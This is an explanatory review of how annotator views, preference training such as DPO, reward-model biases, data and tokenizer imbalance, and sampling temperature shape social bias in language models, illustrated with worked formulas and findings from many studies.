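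Two years later, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked in *Annotators with Attitudes* which annotators give such labels. They recruited 641 Americans on Mechanical Turk and screened them for diversity, though 85% of the final group were White and 59% were liberal. Everyone rated the same 15 posts and then answered questions about their beliefs. People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Race mattered much less. On a five-point scale, Black participants rated these posts 3.85 on average and White participants 3.59, a correlation of about 0.1 in a sample with so few Black participants. More conservative participants rated posts in African American English as more offensive.

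The team also checked Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. Its scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs than to other annotators' ratings. The first study used only fifteen posts, but a second study with 173 annotators and 571 posts gave similar results for anti-Black language.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a more recent study of election posts, also found politics to be the strongest influence. The clearest link was between annotators' political ideology and their use of the label "speculation", at 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Links with education and area of residence were at most 0.15.

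### The Michigan and Prolific study

Pei and Jurgens collected 45,000 responses from 1,484 people recruited through Prolific to match the American population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated how offensive they found 1,500 Reddit comments, on a scale from 1 to 5. Black participants rated the same comment 0.18 points higher than Asian participants did, and White participants rated it 0.10 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

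In another task, 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 work emails. College graduates rated the same email slightly less polite (by 0.15 points) than people with only a high school education did. Black participants rated it 0.19 points more polite than Asian participants did.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the scores the Reddit comments already had from an earlier project. White participants' average ratings correlated with the old scores at 0.66, and those of Black and Asian participants at about 0.4. They inferred that the earlier annotators were probably White. The inference is weak because an average over more people is less noisy, so it will correlate better with almost any other measure. Each comment had about nine ratings, and in a sample that matches the population, five or more would come from White people and about one from a Black person.

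A later re-analysis weakens the main offensiveness result too. Each person rated about 50 comments, so one unusually strict annotator adds 50 high ratings to the total for their race and age group. The original statistical model accounted for differences in offensiveness between comments, but not for how strict each annotator was. When Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) gave each annotator a separate baseline in *Who and What?*, no effect of race, age, gender or education remained significant.

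The estimates barely changed. The gap between Black and Asian participants went from 0.18 to 0.19, but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.50. The 13,036 ratings gave about as much information about this gap as 1,000 independent ones would have. The groups may well differ, but 262 people were too few to show it. Maurer and colleagues did not re-run the politeness analysis, which used the same kind of model and also had about 50 ratings per person. The 2021 study by Sap and colleagues avoids this problem because it averaged each participant's ratings before comparing people.

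### Group averages and individual labels

Datasets that keep every annotator's label make this kind of check possible. Maurer and colleagues analysed four of them. The counts here exclude the incomplete and unreliable records they removed.

| Dataset | Annotators | Labels | Labels per text | Recorded about annotators, among other things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1,385 | 17,693 | 4.0 | race, religion, income, attitudes to hate speech |
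| POPQUORN (the Michigan data on offensiveness) | 262 | 13,036 | 8.7 | race, age, education, occupation |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | 139,379 | 31.7 | country, age, moral values |
| CTDP | 10,958 | 221,087 | 4.7 | politics, whether they have been targets of abuse |

In the first two datasets, no annotator characteristic had a reliable effect by itself, but some mattered for certain texts. In the Michigan data, for example, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. Such patterns are not very stable. When the team split D3CODE's annotators at random into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

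*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of annotators' disagreement over a given text is explained by their socio-demographic characteristics. Across three datasets, no single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

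Groups can differ in their judgments even when knowing someone's group barely helps predict their answer. Suppose that 40% of women and 30% of men find a comment offensive. This ten-point gap is large for anyone deciding whether to remove the comment, yet the best guess for any individual, woman or man, is still "not offensive". Two randomly chosen women would agree 52% of the time, two men 58%, and a woman and a man 54%. Same-sex pairs would thus agree 55% of the time on average, only one point more often than mixed pairs.

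The ecological fallacy is applying a group's average to each of its members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership adds to what a model can learn from a person's own labels. They trained a model to predict the toxicity labels of 5,002 Americans, then gave it extra components for groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. The extra components did not significantly improve predictions, and assigning people to groups at random worked just as well.

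In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographics help a model predict the labels of people whose labels it has never seen. They trained Llama 3 8B on the labels of 2,614 people across five tasks. Giving the model an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for people in the training data, though giving it an identification number for each annotator helped far more. Neither helped with new people. The improvement from demographics came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of characteristics, which the model could use as an identification number.

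Recruiting one person from a group is a poor way to learn what the group thinks. Estimating the group's average view takes multiple members, and seeing how their views differ takes even more.

### Annotators under strain

Most of this research treats annotators as having fixed views. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that labels also depend on an annotator's temporary state, especially distress after long exposure to disturbing material. They suggest that annotators under strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort.

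If annotators make 20% of their choices under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, they choose it 3 points more often overall, for example 53% of the time instead of 50%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove this shift. Shared conditions also reduce the information a large workforce provides. If 1,000 annotators work in teams of 200, and choices within a team correlate at 0.1, they provide as much information as about 48 independent people.

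The paper is a proposal and has no new data. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured the correlation among annotators who rank answers. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers review violent and abusive posts. The paper makes five predictions, one of which is that a preference for comforting answers should grow with exposure. Testing it would require annotator records that only companies hold. There is better evidence for ordinary fatigue. Xu and Jurgens cite studies, some decades old, in which people's answers changed over a session as they tired or looked for shortcuts.

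### Alternatives to a single label

The simplest alternative to a single label is to keep the distribution of annotators' answers. If seven of ten annotators call a comment offensive, developers can train a classifier to output 70% for such comments instead of "yes". This records how many annotators disagreed but not why, and it needs many labels per text. With five annotators per text, a view that 20% of people hold will be missing from about a third of the texts.

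Developers can also train a model to predict each annotator's labels. In one design, a shared network processes the text and a separate final layer for each annotator makes the prediction. The 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues used 5,002 such layers. Newer designs represent each annotator as a list of numbers that the network learns, which works better when each person has labelled only a few texts.

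Chen and colleagues went further and trained language models to imitate both an annotator's labels and explanations. They first trained a model on one person's responses, then trained it to prefer those responses to another annotator's responses to the same texts. They treated the other annotator's responses as valid answers from someone else, not as errors. The trained models' responses were easier to recognise as a particular annotator's than those produced by prompting alone. But a person can only be modelled this way if they have already labelled a good deal of data.

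In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the developer chooses the make-up of a jury, for example twelve people of whom six have been targets of online abuse. The model predicts how each juror would vote and combines the votes. The developer therefore has to state whose views count, though the decision is still not neutral. The main weakness is that the predicted votes may be wrong. The results from 2025 suggest that a system that has no labels from suitable people and relies on demographics alone will do little better than one that ignores who the jurors are.

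A moderation system must still keep or remove each comment, but these methods let developers postpone that decision until they know what the system is for. A children's forum might remove anything that 20% of readers find threatening, while a news archive might set the threshold much higher.

### Language models as annotators

Recruiting enough people from every group is expensive, so some researchers ask language models instead. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that models can be the better choice for estimating what share of a group would find a comment toxic, which is a different task from giving one's own opinion.

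They tested this on 120 comments, each with direct judgements from at least 50 members of the group it concerned. Other people, and several language models, then estimated the group's answer without seeing those judgements. Single estimates from three GPT models were closer to the truth than single estimates by people, including people who belonged to the group. People did worse still when they estimated the views of a group they didn't belong to, and the errors were largest when women estimated men's views. People also tended to underestimate how many members of the group would object.

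Amin and colleagues report that one model estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. This is a lower standard than it sounds, mainly because such small panels are unreliable. Suppose that 60% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's answer is yes or no, so as an estimate of 60% it has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging four women's answers divides this by four, to 0.06. A model whose estimate is wrong by about 25 percentage points has the same squared error. Asking the model again helps little because it tends to make the same error.

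On a separate set of conversations, the study also found that GPT-OSS 120B's error rose steadily as the group became more specific, for example from college-educated people to college-educated Black women. The error was also larger for less common racial groups. When the task was to estimate how much men and non-binary people would differ on each comment, human estimators did significantly better than most models.

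Researchers disagree about whether models predict readers' opinions better if they reason first. Amin and colleagues found that a model's built-in reasoning often made its estimates worse, because the model applied a definition of toxicity instead of predicting opinions. Wang and colleagues instead prompted models to reason about how a particular reader's background might affect their reaction. Averaged over all readers, the predictions correlated with real ratings at 0.54, compared with 0.43 when the models knew nothing about the readers. Accuracy on individual labels stayed at 59%, where guessing would give 50%. The two results are consistent if reasoning helps only when it is about the readers.

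Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar are more sceptical in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026). They had 17 models label 5,000 Bangla comments, and found that labels often changed with the wording of the instructions or with the identity assigned to the model, such as "female" or "male". The models, which included GPT-4o mini and o1, were all old by late 2026. The researchers also count any change of label between identities as bias, but a model asked to estimate women's and men's views separately should sometimes give different answers. The sensitivity to wording is harder to excuse, because the comments and the possible labels stayed the same.

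Amin and colleagues recommend checking model estimates against people from each group. A developer who can't recruit those people can't measure the model's error, and the hardest groups to recruit are often the small or specific ones for which the models did worst.

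## How does a bias that annotators share reach the model?

Majority voting doesn't remove a leaning that most annotators share, and preference training can turn even a slight one into a strong tendency in the model's answers. The mathematics of the training explains how this happens, and why a developer can't tell from annotators' choices alone how much of a leaning is bias.

### From choices to rewards

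To learn from thousands of annotators' choices between two answers to the same prompt, developers need a rule that connects the choices to the quality of each answer. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives every answer a number, called its reward (r), and assumes that

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two answers, A and B, have equal rewards, annotators choose each half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A, called the log-odds.

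The developer then trains a reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single number, to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones. The main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

Without a limit, this would push the main model towards any text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore keep a copy of the model from before preference training, called the reference model, and penalise the new model for moving away from it. Training aims to maximise

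average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(new probability / reference probability) over the answers the new model writes. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the model move further from the reference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method from 2023, is designed to reach the same solution by training the main model directly on the annotators' choices, without a separate reward model.

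### How a slight leaning becomes a strong one

This maximisation has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best probability for an answer y is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the answer, and Z is a number that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1.

Take two answers that differ only in one attribute, such as the name signed at the end, and suppose that the attribute adds c to an answer's reward. Dividing one answer's formula by the other's cancels Z and everything else the answers have in common:

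π(with) / π(without) = [π_ref(with) / π_ref(without)] × exp(c/β)

Adding c to the reward therefore multiplies the odds of the attribute by exp(c/β). If c = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the factor is e³, or about 20, and an even split becomes about 95 to 5.

A reward advantage of 0.3 is small, since annotators comparing the two answers would choose the one with the attribute only 57% of the time. The table gives the exact solution for several strengths of this preference, starting from a reference model that produces the attribute half the time.

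| Annotators choosing the attribute | c | Model's rate, β = 1 | Model's rate, β = 0.3 | Model's rate, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 52% | 57% | 69% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 66% | 88% |
| 57% | 0.30 | 57% | 73% | 95% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 79% | 98% |

When β is 1, the model reproduces the annotators' leaning. Any smaller value amplifies that leaning, making it stronger in the model's output than in the data it learned from. Raising β would reduce this effect, but it would also limit real improvements, because the same formula applies to rewards for accuracy and clarity.

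### Why votes can't separate bias from quality

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, extend the Bradley-Terry model by giving each annotator k a bias θ_k towards some attribute. Let δ be 1 for an answer that has the attribute and 0 for one that does not. Annotator k then prefers A to B with probability

σ( r(A) − r(B) + θ_k × (δ(A) − δ(B)) )

Now add c to the reward of every answer with the attribute, and subtract c from every annotator's bias. The expression inside σ becomes

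r(A) + cδ(A) − r(B) − cδ(B) + (θ_k − c) × (δ(A) − δ(B))

The terms containing c cancel, so the probability of every choice is unchanged. The attribute may be worthless and every annotator biased towards it by 1, or it may be worth 1 and every annotator unbiased. The votes would be equally probable in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show which is true.

Votes can show how annotators differ. Suppose Ana and Ben compare answers that are identical except for the signature, which is either Emily or Greg. Ana picks Emily 73% of the time and Ben 62%, which are log-odds of 1.0 and 0.5, so Ana leans towards Emily by 0.5 more than Ben does. But the votes don't show how much the name Emily itself adds to quality. If it adds nothing, both annotators are biased towards Emily. If it adds 0.5, Ben is unbiased, and if it adds 1.0, Ben is biased against Emily.

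Few people would accept that signing as Emily improves an answer, but that knowledge comes from outside the data. Length is harder to judge, since a longer answer may be padded or more complete. The developer has to make a value judgment about how often an attribute should appear. Ferrara and colleagues describe two natural choices: keep the reference model's rate, along with any bias it already has, or set a target, such as statistical parity. Judgments from a few annotators known to be unbiased would also settle the question, but someone would first have to decide which annotators are unbiased.

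Annotators' votes don't limit which rate a model can be trained toward. In one experiment, the team took a model that signed with women's names 96% of the time and trained it further on its own answers, without any annotators. They brought the rate to about 50%. In other runs, they aimed for 30% and 70% and came within a few points of each.

### The correction, tested on planted biases

Bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) includes a term for annotators' estimated bias toward an attribute, which the developer has to name in advance. It uses this term during training and leaves it out of the finished model. When an annotator chooses the answer with the attribute, the bias term accounts for part of the choice, so the model learns less from it. When an annotator chooses against their estimated bias, the model learns more from that choice.

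Ferrara and colleagues knew of no public preference dataset that identifies its annotators and marks answers by gender or race, so they made one. They took 7,177 pairs of answers and signed most of them with first names from published lists that classify names by gender and as Black or white. Sixty simulated annotators then voted, with an average bias of about 1.0 in log-odds towards women's names and slightly more towards Black-coded names. The team planted these biases, so the experiment tests what training does with a bias and doesn't measure the biases of real annotators.

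The reference version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, used women's names with a probability of about 0.5, and the same was true of Black-coded names. Ordinary DPO raised these probabilities to 0.96 and 0.99. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, were similar. For both models and both attributes, BA-DPO removed between 81% and 95% of the shift, and a separate reward model rated its answers about as highly as DPO's. A method designed for disagreement between groups of annotators removed only 4% to 18%, because it has little to correct when the groups lean the same way.

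The correction worked poorly when the developer declared only one of two biased attributes. With only gender declared, the probability of a Black-coded name stayed at 0.99, and the correction removed 28% of the shift towards women's names.

### Why the trained shift is smaller than the formula predicts

The experiments used β = 0.1. With a bias of about 1.0, the formula predicts a log-odds shift of 1.0 / 0.1 = 10, which would turn an even split into odds of about 22,000 to 1. The actual shift, to 0.96, was about 3.3, which would turn an even split into odds of roughly 27 to 1.

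The main reason is probably that the formula describes the end point of training, and the team stopped after 1,000 steps. In a variant that trained only a small set of added parameters, quadrupling the learning rate raised the final probability of a woman's name from 0.95 to 0.996 in the same number of steps. The simulated votes also leaned slightly less than the average planted bias, because votes from annotators with different biases partly offset one another. On pairs that differed only in the name's gender, the votes leaned by 0.95, which would still predict a shift of 9.5.

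The 0.96 in this experiment is close to the 95% in the worked example only by coincidence. The planted bias was more than three times as large as the one in the example, but training moved the model about a third of the predicted distance.

The learning rate also affects how well the correction works. The votes don't determine whether a shared leaning ends up in the bias term or in the model, so the outcome depends on which one training adjusts faster. At the higher learning rate, the correction removed 72% of the gender shift and 55% of the race shift, compared with 93% and 84% at the lower rate. A developer who copies the method with different settings may get a weaker result.

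### The test with real annotators

The test on real votes covered only length and formatting. It used MultiPref, a public dataset with 30,847 usable choices by 227 annotators. When one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, annotators chose the longer one 73% of the time.

DPO increased the average length of the small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens, and the larger model's from 310 to 378. BA-DPO removed about half of each increase. Because nobody knows the right length, these figures measure how much BA-DPO reduced the increase but not whether that was the right amount.

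The team therefore also checked how well each model's implied rewards predicted votes left out of its training. After DPO, the small model predicted votes 13 percentage points more accurately when the answers differed in length than when they did not, which suggests that it had learned to reward length. BA-DPO reduced this gap to 2 points or less in the small model, and from about 9 points to between 3 and 5 in the larger one.

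Annotators favoured answers with formatting, such as headings and bullet points, about as strongly as they favoured long ones, but DPO raised the small model's rate of formatted answers only from 58% to 62%, which could be chance. A bias that annotators share therefore doesn't always visibly change the model's output.

### What preference data and reward models favour

Other researchers have looked for biases in preference data and in the reward models trained on it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) studied length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness in answers. For each feature, they used a language model to make 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature, and asked three people to judge each pair. They then compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges.

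The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They did worst on jargon and vagueness, where the rate was above half. For lists it was only about 15%, because people liked lists too. On average, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The preference for jargon may not be a shared annotator bias, since people given pairs that differed mainly in jargon did not favour it. In ordinary data, jargon may appear more often in answers that are better for other reasons, so the reward model learns to reward the jargon itself.

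The way developers collect annotators' choices can also introduce bias. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), asking people to pick between two answers tends to favour assertive answers. The paper recommends also collecting ratings and other kinds of feedback, which preserve more of what annotators think.

### Tests with gender and race cues

Much of the evidence on social groups comes from reward models. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on public preference data, then gave them two copies of the same answer with different opening sentences. One model, based on Llama 2 7B, had learned from a Reddit legal advice forum, where readers' upvotes stood in for annotators' choices. It preferred the copy beginning "I am a woman" to the one beginning "I am a man" about 90% of the time, and "I am black"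 to "I am white" about 79% of the time.

These percentages exaggerate the strength of the preference, because even a tiny difference in score decides between two otherwise identical answers. A better test is whether the sentences can make the model score a worse answer higher. When the better answer began "I am a man" and the worse one "I am a woman", the model's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points from about 79%. Such sentences also strongly affected reward models built on six other language models, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that the bias came from the preference data. That is plausible, but the bias could also have come from the large text collections that all seven language models had already learned from.

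Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, put the cue in the user's prompt instead. A recent reward model from the Skywork series gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. This test and the earlier one measure different things, although their results seem to contradict each other. In the earlier test, the sentence described whoever wrote the answer.

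A bias that annotators share reaches the model when the reward model favours different answers for different people, for example detailed advice for men and reassurance for women. Raising the score of every answer to men's prompts by the same amount would not affect training by itself, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between answers to the same prompt. Demir and colleagues found signs that the favoured answers differed between groups, since the advantage of white and male prompts was larger for answers that the model had written in response to those prompts. They also found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups.

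Researchers disagree about whether better reward models are fairer. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) tested eight leading reward models and found significant differences in average reward between demographic groups in all of them, though the differences were smaller in two of the best. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, compared 24 models using sentence pairs from StereoSet. Models that ranked higher on a standard benchmark tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race (correlation 0.56) and religion (0.52), but slightly worse at avoiding those about gender (−0.37).

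Five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely all tended to prefer sentences that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but favoured stereotypes about gender and occupations. These opposite preferences can cancel out and make the overall score look neutral. One possible explanation for the difference is that stereotypes about race and religion are more often openly hostile, and developers train reward models to penalise hostile text.

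### Tests with dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples, each in standard English and in a rule-based translation into African American English. The models chose the preferred answer about 4 percentage points less often on the translated examples, and the drop was significant for 12 models. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, one model correctly preferred a refusal, but it preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the same request was in African American English.

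All 17 models also gave higher scores to replies in standard English, even when the prompt was in African American English. Only the reply changed in this test, so the difference in scores would train the model to answer dialect speakers in standard English. Whether that counts as bias depends partly on what those speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which dialect speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

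The rule-based translations may account for part of the result, because reward models could be giving awkward text lower scores. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no clear difference. These texts were mostly tweets, though, and the models scored them without a prompt, which is far from their normal use.

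In a later study, *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models reasoning problems in standard English and African American English, with the same correct answer in both versions. Eight models showed a significant preference, but the preferred dialect varied with the task. On average, the models gave higher scores to standard English for problems about algorithms and to African American English for logic and planning, and all of these effects were small. The results are evidence against a uniform penalty on African American English. They are weaker evidence of what a model would learn in training, because Yang changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer fixed, and a difference in score between two prompts can cancel out in the Bradley-Terry formula.

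## How does imbalance in the data become bias in the output?

Preference training can strengthen a leaning that annotators share, but a model can also learn bias from unlabelled text, because the text contains much more about some groups than others. This imbalance makes the model's predictions less accurate for the groups the text covers less. The procedure that picks words from those predictions can then turn a modest difference in the predictions into a large difference in the output.

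### Why average loss favours the majority

In pretraining, the loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training lowers the average loss over the whole collection, so a group that supplies 5% of the examples has 5% of the weight in that average.

Suppose that a certain word is the right continuation 90% of the time for a group with 95% of the data, and 20% of the time for a group with the other 5%. If nothing in the passage lets the model tell the groups apart, it must give the word the same probability, q, for both. Overall the word is right

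0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.865

or 86.5% of the time, so the average loss is

−0.865 log q − 0.135 log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q is 86.5%, which is 3.5 percentage points from the larger group's figure and 66.5 from the smaller group's. Compared with using each group's own figure, the shared prediction adds about 0.006 to the larger group's loss and 1.13 to the smaller group's, about 200 times as much.

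Learning to tell the groups apart would lower the average loss from 0.40 to 0.33. If the smaller group supplied only 0.5% of the data, learning the same distinction would lower the average by less than 0.007. Training therefore does much less to teach the model distinctions that matter only for very small groups.

Many passages contain clues, such as a name or a dialect, and a model that recognises them can make separate predictions for each group. However, it still has fewer examples of the smaller group to learn from. A simple estimate of the 90% figure from 950 examples has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, compared with nearly 6 points for an estimate of the 20% figure from 50 examples.

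Giving both groups equal weight would not help a model that can't tell them apart. Its best prediction would move to 55%, which is off by 35 points for each group.

The groups in this example differ by 70 points, but the model makes the same predictions for both. It describes the smaller group as if it were the larger one, which removes the difference rather than amplifying it.

### Too little about a group, too little by it, or too few roles

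A group can be scarce in training data in several ways, and adding text fixes only some of them. When there is too little text about a group, the model uses patterns from larger groups instead, as in the example above. When there is too little text by a group, the model may have plenty of information about its members, but only from outsiders' descriptions, and it handles their language or dialect badly. Filters that discard text written in dialect make this second kind of scarcity worse.

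A group can also appear often but in few roles. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) searched Dolma, the corpus used to train the first OLMo models, for sentences that mentioned any of 220 occupations. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with words for women than with words for men, and the one most strongly linked to women was "homemaker", at 84.8%. More text of the same kind would add mentions of women, but in the same roles.

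Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) show in *Rewriting History* that the roles text gives men and women affect a model's bias even when the amount of text stays the same. They took partly trained versions of two OLMo 2 models, changed pronouns to the less expected gender in documents that mentioned a stereotyped profession, and then repeated a short stretch of pretraining. Afterward, they tested whether the models could tell which person a pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and those that went against it.

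Bias fell in both models, for professions associated with men and for those associated with women. The researchers also repeated the same stretch of training on the original text, so the changed pronouns are the likely cause. Some bias remained, however. The retraining covered only a small part of early pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last.

### Languages with little text

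The largest imbalances are between languages. Somali has about 25 million speakers, roughly as many as Dutch. *SomaliWeb v1* (Dahir, 2026) combined three public sources of Somali text and removed duplicates, very short pages and poor-quality text, which left 819,322 documents with about 303 million words. Dolma, which is almost entirely English, has about three trillion tokens, roughly ten thousand times as much.

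Imbalance also affects the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. A common method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together, until the vocabulary reaches a fixed size. When most of the text is English, common English words become single tokens, while Somali words are split into several. On 1,012 Somali sentences, the tokenizer that OpenAI used for the original GPT-4 produced 60,010 tokens, while one that Dahir trained on Somali produced 35,867 with a vocabulary about a sixth of the size. Companies usually charge by the token, so a Somali speaker would pay 67% more for the same text with the first tokenizer than with the second. The model would also take longer to write an answer, and less text would fit into its context window, the amount it can process at once.

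Newer tokenizers have reduced this disparity but not removed it. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) tested 11 tokenizers and found that every African language in the main comparison needed more tokens per word than English on all of them. On the GPT-5 tokenizer, the median was 1.88 times as many, and Amharic needed 7.4 times as many. Somide treats these ratios as a measure of the extra tokens needed to express the same meaning, which probably overstates the difference for languages that pack more meaning into each word. For example, if an Amharic translation has three words for every four in English, it needs about 5.6 times as many tokens. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the token counts of whole translated sentences.

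The number of tokens needed to write text in a given language depends heavily on the developer's choice of vocabulary. According to *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Bengali needs 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but about 4.5 times as many with Qwen2.5's and Mistral's.

It is harder to show that poor tokenisation makes answers worse. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 on the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. On average, accuracy was 30 percentage points lower in the African languages. For the ten models with public tokenisers, languages with more tokens per word tended to have lower accuracy in all 50 combinations of model and subject, although only 12 of these trends remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But languages with little training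 text have both poor tokenisation and poor accuracy, and Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of tokenisation from that of scarce training text.

Their results show that tokenisation isn't the whole explanation. DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 use the same tokeniser, but the gap between English and the African languages was 34 points for V3 and 23 for R1, which was trained to reason before answering.

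### Temperature and the sharpening of output

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a separate procedure then chooses one. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40% in a story about an engineer. If the procedure picks words in proportion to their probabilities, about 60 of 100 engineers will be men. If it always picks the most likely word, all 100 will be men.

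Most systems use something in between, which developers control with a setting called temperature (T). The procedure raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new p(word) = p(word)^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all words)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the procedure squares them, which gives 0.36 and 0.16, or about 69% and 31% after rescaling. Temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together.

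| Original split | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 | Always the likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 64 to 36 | 69 to 31 | 88 to 12 | 100 to 0 |
| 75 to 25 | 83 to 17 | 90 to 10 | 99.6 to 0.4 | 100 to 0 |
| 90 to 10 | 96 to 4 | 99 to 1 | over 99.9 to under 0.1 | 100 to 0 |

Developers lower the temperature because unlikely words are often mistakes, but this also makes words that describe rare kinds of people less likely. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely words, just enough for their probabilities to reach a chosen total. With a total of 90%, a 60 to 40 split between two words stays the same, but a 95 to 5 split becomes 100 to 0.

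At moderate settings, the method a model uses to choose words can have a small effect on bias. Thaler and colleagues generated more than three million texts with three versions of OLMo, using four ways of choosing words, including a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. For each model, these settings and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in how often the texts were about women.

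Other models produce far more uniform output. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models invent more than 1.5 million workers in 41 American occupations, each in a separate conversation. In the median occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave 100% of the workers the same gender, while GPT-4 did so for 99% and Gemini 2.5 for 89%.

Temperature alone is unlikely to explain this. Turning a split of 60 to 40 into 99 to 1 would take a temperature of about 0.09, and the study used the companies' default settings, which are normally much higher. The models' probabilities were probably already lopsided, which preference training can cause.

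The dominant gender sometimes went against the stereotype. In 16% of model-occupation pairs, most of the invented workers were of the gender that is in the minority among real workers. Women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most of their chefs women.

### Do models mirror their data or amplify it?

Even a model whose probabilities exactly match its training data will exaggerate differences in frequency when the sampling temperature is below 1. Researchers disagree about whether models' probabilities are themselves more unequal than the data.

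In a July 2026 commentary, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji describe language models as "not just mirrors but amplifiers of bias". They conclude that cleaner training data will probably not be enough. They cite studies in which models exaggerated human biases, and others in which models had biases that seem to be absent from their data, such as a preference for text written by language models. They also report that many biases have grown from one generation of models to the next.

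These are reasons for concern, but most of them don't show amplification. Amplification means exaggerating a bias that is already in the data, so a bias that isn't in the data doesn't count. If bias grows between model generations, the cause could be changes in the data, since companies change both data and training methods with each release. Training is more clearly the cause when bias grows as a model repeatedly learns from its own output, and *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that most gender gaps between professions widened under those conditions. Of the five studies that the commentary cites as evidence of exaggeration, at least two compare models with people in psychology experiments, and another compares generated images with real-world statistics. None of these comparisons involves the training data.

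*Laissez-Faire Harms* (2025), a study of stories written by language models, has the same limitation. In 2023, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 stories from five models, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0. Some prompts asked for one successful character, such as a student who excels at a subject. Others asked for two characters of unequal standing, such as a star student who helps a struggling one. Minority characters were scarce in the first kind of story and common in the second, usually as the person who needed help. Claude 2.0 named the struggling student Juan 1,380 times and the star student Juan once.

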